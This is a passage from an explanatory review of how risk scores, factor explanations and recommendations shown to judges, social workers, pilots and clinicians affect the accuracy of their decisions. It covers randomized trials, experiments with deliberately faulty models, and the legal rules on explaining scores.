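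| Share of cases | Wisconsin, PSA hidden | Wisconsin, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |

When judges in Utah and Wisconsin saw the PSA, their decisions matched its recommendations about 6 percentage points more often, but the effect on defendants differed. Utah judges were usually harsher than the recommendation, so moving towards it meant less cash bail. When Wisconsin judges disagreed with the recommendation, they were sometimes harsher and sometimes more lenient, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Whether a recommendation makes a court harsher or more lenient therefore depends on how the court was already deciding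 cases and on the local policy that turns the scores into advice.

More agreement isn't necessarily an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a mistake if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or released someone without bail who then got into trouble. Nobody can observe the first kind of mistake in a single case, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups. The share of mistakes can be written as:

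**share given cash bail + 2 × share released who then got into trouble − share who would get into trouble if released**

The researchers can observe the first two quantities but not the third. The third should be the same in both groups, because the cases that came with the PSA were chosen at random, so subtracting one group's total from the other's removes it.

By this measure, showing the PSA didn't significantly change the share of mistakes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) notes that the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge, so it can't show how judges in general respond. The measure also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and a court that considers one kind worse could reach a different conclusion about the PSA from the same data.

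*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, found hints that the PSA widened an existing gap between the sexes. The PSA seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at every risk level and stricter for men with high scores, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the finding that the PSA didn't change the judge's error rates holds across gender and race. A gap in how often men and women get bail could still have widened without a clear change in errors.

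Judges often overrule these tools, so it matters how well they choose when to do so. In the study of 62 judges discussed earlier, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) added facts from case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and the pretrial officer's recommendation, to a model that predicted each judge's decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these facts made the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm easier to predict, but not those of the judges who did worse. The better judges seem to have used the extra facts consistently, while the others seem to have reacted to something else. The better judges may need only a bare score, provided they know that it leaves those facts out.

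A sentencing tool in Virginia had less encouraging results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), judges' departures from the tool's advice varied with the offender's age, job, marital status and race, and led to longer sentences for Black offenders. The tool's influence on judges also shrank over time. A trial covering only the first few months after a court adopts a new format could therefore overstate its lasting effect.

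### Child protection teams in Colorado

The best evidence about outcomes comes from a trial in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and chose about 30% of them. For a random half of the families, the team could look up a score for each child's risk of removal from home, on the same kind of 1-to-20 scale that the screeners in *Sibyl* used.

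The workers saw no explanation of why a score was high or low, but they knew that the model relied mainly on records of the family's history with child protection and didn't use the new allegation. The screen also showed the probability of removal for each score, which rose from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Workers seem to have discussed only the score. They knew that the risk didn't rise evenly, but a team that talks about "a 15" and "a 20" can easily forget that the second child is more than three times as likely to be removed.

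Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the corresponding probability was a little under 5%. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. All six kinds of visit became less frequent, which makes a real benefit more believable, but the evidence for any one of them is modest.

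The teams investigated about as many families as before and were hardly more likely to investigate a child with a high score than one with a low score, so they didn't get these results by following the score. Two things may help explain why high scores rarely led to more investigations. State law can require an investigation because of the new allegation, whatever the family's history, and many high-scoring children had been investigated recently, so another visit might have added little.

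The teams did choose different children to investigate when they had the score, though. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than when teams had no score. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had no score, even though the investigators normally didn't see the score.

The teams' written notes suggest how the score may have helped them. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, including those in which the notes expressed uncertainty or the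 discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

This explanation fits the results, but the changes in wording were small, and the researchers chose the groups of words themselves. They also can't rule out that just seeing a number reminded workers to think about the family's history. A trial that showed some teams a list of past events instead of a score could have tested that.

The arrangement was close to ideal for a bare score. The score was mostly about the past, while the information only the workers had was mostly about the new call. Because they knew this, they could use the score for the past and their own knowledge for the call. If the score had already used the allegation, the workers would have found it harder to avoid counting the same facts twice.

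Grimon and Mills also looked for effects on inequality. When workers did not see the score, Black children with below-average risk scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. When workers saw it, the rates were about the same, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Differences in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, though none of these changes was statistically significant.

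If the county had instead investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did. Grimon and Mills estimate that this rule would not have prevented more harm, even on assumptions that favoured it. So the score seems to have reduced disparities because people could depart from it, while in the Virginia courts departures made racial disparities worse. Letting people overrule a score can help or hurt disadvantaged groups, so an institution has to check the effect of its own overrides.

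### Rewording a number is different from listing factors

"20%" and "20 out of 100" contain the same information, but a list of factors contains information that neither does. The studies of number formats therefore don't show that it makes little difference whether people see factors or a score. In the office with the worthless records, naming the factor would show the staff which cases were overrated, whereas rewriting 31% as "31 out of 100" wouldn't.

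In most of these experiments, every participant also saw the facts of the case. Green and Chen's participants all read the facts the model used, which were the defendant's age, charge and criminal record, whether or not they saw its score. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a score when people already have the factors. It didn't test how people decide with the score alone, or with software that picks out the few factors that matter most.

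In experiments with imaginary cases, participants also know only what is on the page about the defendant. They can't remember, for example, that an earlier missed court date was a clerk's mistake. Risk factors should be most useful to people with that kind of private knowledge, so these experiments may underestimate the value of showing factors.

The PSA trials involved real judges and defendants, but the printout combined scores, inputs and a recommendation. Judges who changed their decisions could have been responding to any of these, so the trials can't show whether the inputs made the scores more useful or went unread.

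The Colorado researchers had planned to compare the formats directly. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public register of economists' experiments, describes four groups of cases, in which teams would have seen no tool, the score alone, an explanation alone, or both. The explanation would have combined factor contributions with a tool for changing the facts, like two of the displays in *Sibyl*. In September 2022 the researchers added that the agency had asked them, for practical reasons, to limit the trial to the score alone or no tool.

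The original plan would probably have been too small anyway, and the researchers had said so about the groups with only a score or only an explanation. The completed trial had over 2,000 children in each group and only just detected the score's effect on injuries. If the difference between showing factors and showing a score is half as large, a trial would need at least five times as many children in each group to detect it.

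## Which format does less harm when the model is wrong

The trials in courts and child protection tested tools that were mostly working as intended. To find out what happens when a tool is wrong, researchers usually have to give people bad output on purpose, which they can't ethically do in decisions about real defendants or children. They have done it in flight simulators and with medical case histories, and they have also studied one American county where a software fault produced bad output by accident.

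### Status displays and command displays

Aviation researchers distinguish between status displays, which describe the situation (such as "ice on the tail"), and command displays, which give an instruction (such as "raise the flaps").

A recommendation such as "prescribe an anticoagulant" is a command, and a list of risk factors is mostly status information. A risk score is harder to classify because it names no action but also describes nothing the user can check. A pilot who is told there is "ice on the tail" can check that against the feel of the controls, but a doctor who is shown "31%" has nothing similar to check it against. A score becomes more like a command when an institution attaches a threshold and a label to it.

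Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested the two kinds of display on 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches and ran into icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make things worse.

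Both aids helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with either aid did worse than pilots with none. Wrong commands did more damage than wrong status information, and errors were also especially harmful when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

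Nine pilots per group is a small sample, but Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar result for command-and-control decisions, as described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a specific best option.

According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots in the icing experiment erred mainly by following the aid when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. This is automation bias, which means following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

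Automation bias can occur even when an aid doesn't tell people what to do. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also listed the steps to take, or one that also carried out those steps once the student agreed. Automation bias appeared with all three aids and didn't depend on how much the aid did.

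Even the simplest of those aids stated a conclusion. A student could confirm most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, but had less reason to once the answer was on the screen. In two earlier studies of the same kind, 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis, and those who did had generally not checked it properly. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. A risk score is also a conclusion, so people may accept it unchecked even though it doesn't tell them what to do.

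### Helicopter pilots and a suggested route

In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (2022), Friesen, Borst and colleagues had eight pilots fly simulated missions with each of three displays. A plain map showed the helicopter, its targets and any bad weather. An advisory display added a suggested route to the map. A constraint display instead added every point where the pilot could safely turn, with rings showing how much distance each turn would add. The same software produced both additions and considered only routes with a single turn.

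With each display, the pilots met two situations that the software couldn't handle. In one, the shortest route needed two turns and went through a gap between two areas of bad weather. In the other, new bad weather appeared on the map but the software ignored it. The table shows how many pilots chose the best route.

| Situation | Plain map | Suggested route | Constraints shown |
|---|---|---|---|
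| Gap between two areas of bad weather | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New bad weather that the software ignored | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The advisory display included everything on the plain map, so these pilots chose worse routes with more information. When new weather appeared, the suggested route ran straight through it, and the pilots knew that the suggestion was wrong. Half of them still flew round the weather on the side that the route had favoured, which was the longer way. Friesen and colleagues think the earlier suggestion had primed them. (The differences between displays were statistically significant for the gap but not for the new weather.)

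Putting a recommendation at the top of a screen and the facts underneath, as the PSA printout does, is therefore risky. Once people have seen the recommendation, the facts may have little influence.

The pilots still liked the suggested route best, particularly when new weather had made it wrong. Some complained that the constraint display was hard to learn and took too much work. That display also did no better than the plain map, so the experiment is evidence against recommending a route but not for describing the situation more elaborately.

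The suggested route did have one advantage. On the course without surprise weather, the pilots never overestimated how far their fuel would take them when they had the suggestion, compared with four times with the plain map and five times with the constraints. An institution that removes recommendations to avoid the harm from wrong ones also loses the benefit of correct ones.

### Seven probabilities, one probability or similar pictures

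Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared formats in a medical task. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, to diagnose pictures of pigmented skin lesions. There were seven possible diagnoses, three of them malignant. Participants gave a diagnosis on their own and then saw output from a neural network, which came in one of three formats:

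- a probability for each of the seven diagnoses;
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant;
- similar pictures with known diagnoses.

Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% with the seven probabilities and didn't improve with the other two formats. This doesn't show that a single probability is a bad format in general, because the output has to match the decision. A doctor who sees that a lesion has an 84% chance of being malignant doesn't know which of the three malignant diagnoses is correct, but may know enough to order a biopsy.

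The similar pictures came closest to giving the doctors evidence they could weigh for themselves, but the doctors mostly didn't use them. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a lesion with the pictures and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and opened fewer pictures as they went on.

Tschandl and colleagues then deliberately made the network wrong by swapping its probabilities whenever it favoured the correct diagnosis, so that a random incorrect one ranked first. Among the 155 participants in this part of the study, a median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a median loss of 6.3. Doctors at every level of experience did worse, although all of them had already committed to their own diagnosis.

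The researchers tested faulty output only with the seven probabilities, so they can't say which format does the least harm. The similar pictures might have done very little harm, since people who ignore an output can't be misled by it. But for the same reason, the pictures helped little when the network was right. A designer choosing a format therefore needs to know how much harm each one does when the model is wrong, how much it helps when the model is right, and how often the model is wrong.

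Newer models are probably wrong less often. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on over two million skin images improved clinicians' accuracy by 11% on the same general kind of image. But errors may be concentrated in certain patients. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI performed worse on darker skin. It also notes that only 3 of the 53 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis of AI in this field were prospective, so most relied on existing images. A clinic whose patients differ from those in the images could therefore see many more errors than it expects.

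### Whether explanations expose a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations of how a model reached its answer protect people when the model reasons badly. In their study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest x-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

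Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Medical Xpress (2023) gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and the table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with it.

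| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they might have helped quite a lot or made things slightly worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations in a discussion of how transparency can be counterproductive. But accuracy fell further without explanations, so this experiment shows they gave little protection, not that they did harm.

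It is also a weak test of named risk factors. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour as saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A highlighted area of an x-ray doesn't show that the model is using the patient's age. A line reading "aged 80 or over: +40 points" would, and a clinician could then ask whether age alone should count for so much.

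Image-based explanations don't seem to add much even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the display also highlighted parts of the scan. The gain from highlighting was too small to distinguish from chance.

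### Wrong factors can persuade people too

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that named factors. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with diabetes, and the researchers compared those doses with an expert panel's.

| What the clinician saw | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence out of 10 |
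|---|---|---|
| Patient's record only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Record and recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Record, recommended dose and factors | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The factors clearly raised confidence. They may also have made the doses more accurate, but the difference in accuracy between the last two rows wasn't statistically significant.

For ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations so that factors appeared with the wrong contributions. The clinicians still saw the AI's dose, but the benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for junior doctors. So bad factors can make a useful recommendation less helpful. However, the researchers measured benefit by combining accuracy with confidence, so some of the loss could have come from doctors who saw that the factors made no sense and sensibly became less sure.

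*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately by having 240 members of the public judge whether used cars were overpriced. An AI model gave each participant an overall verdict based on each car's photographs and technical details. Half also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the details alone. Like risk factors, these partial verdicts lie between the data and the final answer.

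With the partial verdicts, participants followed correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). They became more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. The change came from cases in which the two partial verdicts agreed. Showing conflicting verdicts made no difference to what people decided.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. The participants' reaction was therefore a mistake, though they couldn't have known that from what was on the screen. It wasn't foolish, because in everyday use agreement would probably be some evidence that the AI was right.

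Whether the partial verdicts do more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right and how bad each kind of error is. In 100 decisions, 75 of which the AI gets right, the partial verdicts lead people to accept about 3.7 more correct verdicts and 1.5 more wrong ones. The net gain of 2.2 correct decisions was not statistically significant. If accepting a wrong verdict is three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the extra harm counts as 4.6 and outweighs the gain of 3.7. If the two errors are equally bad, the partial verdicts would do more harm than good if the AI were right less than about 55% of the time.

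Written explanations did somewhat better in the same experiment. With them, people followed 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9%, and rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, down slightly from 40.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the data don't show a clear difference between the two effects. Even participants who saw both the explanations and the partial verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every verdict.

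In other experiments, explanations did help people catch errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes one in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI was unreliable. Wrong explanations in both pictures and words misled people, but they were more likely to question the AI when the two conflicted. The opposite happened with the cars, perhaps because a contradiction between two explanations is easier to interpret than a disagreement between two verdicts.

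Expertise also matters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations of skin diagnoses increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. But experts in the skin-cancer experiment also did worse with faulty output, which is a reason not to rely too much on expertise as a safeguard.

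The case for showing factors is therefore strongest when the user can check them against other evidence. The sepsis physicians could dismiss a flagged history of heart valve disease because the notes contained a recent heart scan, but a used-car buyer has no such way to check an AI's assessment of the photographs. Checking a factor also exposes the model's mistake only if the model used that factor, and an explanation added afterwards may list factors it didn't use.

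### Allegheny County's faulty scores

The best evidence from real decisions comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault then made some of the score's inputs wrong, often entering zero where the family had a record. Most of the scores that workers saw were correct or nearly so, but some were much too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

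Workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely after the tool was introduced, so they were using it, but they didn't follow it blindly. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest these were good decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

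The tool also marked an investigation as mandatory if a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18 on the scale, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline. Workers investigated only 66% of the families with this mark, and 57% of those who had it because of the fault. They overrode wrong marks somewhat more often than right ones, but still followed most of the wrong ones. They were much better at compensating for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

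Workers may not have noticed the fault. They could hear the call and open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. A worker who judged the family from those sources would often have made a decision that fit the correct score better than the displayed one, without suspecting the software. The study also couldn't compare formats, because every worker saw the same one.

The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues shows that a bare score needn't lead to automation bias if people have another source of facts and know how to use it. They point out that the workers they studied had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less practised at reading the records and less likely to open them.

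The tool showed neither its inputs nor any explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have led workers to discover the fault, but might also have led them to trust the summary and stop reading the records. Suppose the screen had listed "earlier referrals: 0" for a family with five. Opening the file would have revealed the mistake at once, but a worker who believed the screen would have had little reason to open it.

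## Choosing, testing and justifying the output of a high-stakes classifier

Institutions usually have to choose a format using evidence as incomplete as Allegheny County's. Five questions narrow the choice. The first is what action the output will inform, because the other answers depend on it.

### Five design questions

| Question | Answer | Format it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What action is the user choosing? | Whether to do one particular thing | Probability | Strong, if the probability is calibrated |
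| | Who gets a limited number of places | Ranked list with probabilities | Strong for finding the riskiest cases, weak for doing the most good |
| | Which treatment or support to give | Changeable factors | Thin: hardly anyone has tested whether the plans improve |
| What does the user know that the model doesn't? | Nothing useful | Score, or letting the model decide | Fairly strong |
| | Facts the model never uses | Score and a list of the model's inputs | Moderate: online experiments and one child-protection trial |
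| | That some inputs are wrong or misleading | Factors behind this case's score | Thin: mostly theory |
| How much time does the user have? | A few minutes | A few factors the user can check | Thin: nobody knows how many |
| What does each error cost? | A wrong output could do serious harm | No recommendation, at least until the user has studied the case | Moderate: small simulator studies |
| Who may contest the result? | The person it describes | A score that is the sum of its factors | A matter of law and fairness more than of experiments |

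Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates each patient's chance of an emergency return within 30 days, and enough nurses for 50 home visits a week. A scheduler chooses the 50 patients, and each nurse decides what to do in the patient's home. The hospital can use the same model to build a screen for each decision. The scheduler gets a ranked list with probabilities, and the nurse gets the patient's changeable risk factors, such as a confusing set of pills.

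The staff on the ward may know things that aren't in the model's data. If a patient is moving in with a daughter and the model has no data on living arrangements, a list of the model's inputs is enough to show the staff that the estimate may be too high. If the record lists three appointments as missed when the hospital had cancelled them, the staff need to know whether those entries raised this patient's score. They can't check twenty factors in the three minutes they have for each patient, so the hospital might show only those that raised the score a lot and that the staff could check.

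An unnecessary visit wastes an hour, so the hospital can let the software recommend visits even if it is sometimes wrong. If the same software recommended stopping a blood thinner, a mistake could kill someone, so the doctor should study the case before seeing any recommendation.

A patient who gets no visit will probably never hear about the list, but someone refused by a bank or jailed by a court may want to challenge the score. To do that, they need to know which factors went into it, and a point score shows them. Factor contributions are less useful for a challenge because the person can't simply subtract one from the score. Experiments with judges, doctors and social workers have measured what the decision-maker did, so they provide little evidence about which format helps the person challenging the score.

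The answers can conflict. A bank might want a complicated model for its accuracy and a readable one for its customers. Before choosing between them, it should measure how much accuracy the readable model loses, since the loss was small or zero in the home-loan and seizure examples.

### When to show nothing

Designers can also have the tool show nothing in some cases. One reason is that ignoring advice may have a downside for the judge, as McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A judge who releases a defendant against the tool's advice may get more blame for a later crime than one who had no advice.

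In the threshold rule, the extra blame, B, adds to M, the cost of a miss. After advice to detain, the judge therefore detains the defendant when:

**p > F / (F + M + B)**

Here p is the judge's own estimate of the risk after considering the advice. If F, the loss from a false alarm, is 1, M is 4 and B is 5, the advice lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%. A judge who knows something reassuring and puts the risk at 15% should release the defendant but detains him. The judge has estimated the risk correctly, so better information wouldn't help. A risk score can have the same effect if the judge reads a high number as advice to detain.

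One remedy is to give advice only when the algorithm is fairly sure. McLaughlin and Spiess use an example in which the judge has one clue and the algorithm has another. Each clue is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to at least 1. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the example gives these shares of wrong decisions:

| What the judge gets | Judge who doesn't fear blame | Judge who never overrules advice |
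|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25% | 25% |
| Advice in every case | 12.5% | 25% |
| Advice only when the algorithm's clue is below 0.25 or above 0.75 | 9.4% | 12.5% |

A judge who never overrules the advice gains nothing from getting it in every case, because the algorithm's clue replaces the judge's own. Withholding the advice in the middle half of cases, where the judge's own clue is most useful, halves this judge's errors.

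Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested selective advice on 1,096 online participants, who estimated how likely each of 50 defendants was to break the terms of their release. In the groups that got advice, participants made their own estimate first and could revise it if they were then shown the algorithm's. For one group, software decided when to show the algorithm's estimate. It had learned from 6,250 earlier estimates when people were likely to be less accurate than the algorithm.

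In the table below, the accuracy score is 1 minus the average squared error. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The false-alarm column gives the share of defendants who kept the terms but whom participants expected to break them. The last column gives the share of those who broke the terms whom participants missed.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy score | False alarms | Misses |
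|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| When the software expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Selective advice gave better estimates than constant advice but led to more misses. If 30% of defendants break the terms, as in the data behind the algorithm, selective advice avoids about 106 false alarms per 1,000 defendants and adds about 29 misses. A court that considers a miss more than about four times as bad as a false alarm would do better with constant advice, unless it lowered its threshold when using selective advice.

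People also took rare advice more seriously. They accepted it 74% of the time when the software chose when to show it and 68% when it appeared at random, but only 31% when it always appeared. Most of the difference seems to come from how rarely people saw the advice rather than from good timing. This helps when the advice is right, but rare advice could do more damage when it is wrong.

Noti and Chen's participants had no private information, so their experiment doesn't test the case of the judge who privately knows a reassuring fact. It does show that seeing an algorithm's estimate can make a person's good guess worse, and that software can be trained to prevent some of this harm.

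A later paper supports designing advice around the person who gets it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), online participants each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with help from randomly assigned algorithms. They did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than either people working alone or the best algorithm alone.

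### The same model accuracy, different decisions

Good results in tests without a user aren't enough to justify choosing a tool, though institutions often choose one on that basis. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

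The result depended on who was better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either. When the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's. In one set of experiments, the researchers used the same display and the same kind of participants for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
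| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, but people using it were right 69% of the time on one and 90% on the other. Nobody could have predicted either result from the AI's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

In their analysis, neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that adding factors will improve any tool, but the result averages over many kinds of explanation and many users who had no private information.

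Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a follow-up in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for the studies and extract the results. It covers 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This time, people gained more when the AI gave an explanation, though the studies that included explanations may have differed in other ways. The follow-up covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so it is weak evidence about risk scores.

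If the model alone is usually best, an institution might let it decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues' findings on fact-checking support this division. Where the law or good sense requires a person to decide, the institution has to measure that person's decisions with each format.

### A test that could decide between formats

Researchers could run such a test with one model and several hundred closed cases whose outcomes are known. They would randomly assign experienced staff to four groups and give every group the same case files. The first group would see only the files, the second would also see the score, the third would also see the factors, and the fourth would see both.

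The staff need real information that the model doesn't have. In child protection, this could be a recording of the original call, if the model uses only the family's past records. Some staff should also learn about the records themselves, for example that a certain office often enters referrals under the wrong family, because risk factors should help most when staff know this kind of thing.

The researchers would plant an error in perhaps a fifth of the cases. For example, they could change a family's five earlier referrals to zero, then recalculate the score and the factors from the false record so that every format contains the same error. Participants should know, as real staff should, that the tool can be wrong, but not how often or where.

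The test should measure the quality of the final decisions by the total harm from errors, which is the number of false alarms times the harm of each, plus the number of misses times the harm of each. Agreement with the model, trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes. The helicopter pilots liked the suggested route best, although it led them to worse choices.

Researchers should report the loss separately for sound and faulty cases, because real faults will be rarer or more common than the planted ones. Suppose the average loss per 100 decisions turns out like this:

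| | Sound cases | Faulty cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 12 | 45 |
| Score and factors | 14 | 33 |

If e is the share of faulty cases in real use, the score alone has a loss of 12(1 − e) + 45e, and the score with factors has a loss of 14(1 − e) + 33e. These losses are equal when e is one in seven. An institution should show only the score if its tool is wrong less often than that, and add the factors if it is wrong more often.

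The test would need about 2,600 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 20% to 17%. That means 65 people per group judging 40 cases each, and somewhat more people in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. That is a lot of social workers, but recruiting them would be far easier than finding thousands more children for a live trial.

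A serious drawback of closed cases is that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Noti and Chen avoided this by using only defendants whom courts had released, but those people were probably less risky than the rest. The best format from the first test therefore needs a live trial, without planted faults. The trial should last long enough to show whether staff lose interest in the tool, as judges in Virginia seem to have done.

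### What the law requires

Most laws on scores protect the person whom the score describes. They say much less about what the person deciding should see.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders who refuse credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Telling the applicant that their score was too low isn't enough. So American lenders have to be able to name factors, even if their own staff see only a score.

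American courts have more freedom. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, when sentencing Eric Loomis, although the company kept its formula secret. But judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and reports that contain it must carry a warning to judges that the formula is secret and that the score describes groups of similar offenders. Given how little explanations helped clinicians who used a biased model, a written warning probably does little.

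The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. After the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, this can apply to a credit score if a lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court considered how much the company has to explain. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the company doesn't have to hand over a complex formula or describe every step, but the person must be able to understand which of their data it used and how. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's right to the information.

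The court also suggested that a company could show how far different data would have changed the result. The Colorado screeners rarely found a similar tool, which let them change facts, helpful. This kind of explanation may suit a rejected borrower better, because the borrower wants to know what would have changed the answer.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied both rulings on 21 October 2026. SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had given companies about him. For enquiries from the same bank, the estimated chance that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation. The court found that listing types of data with grades from "++" to "–" wasn't enough. According to Pfitzer, SCHUFA would also have to explain how it arrived at the grades, how it weighted the types of data, and why the scores varied so much.

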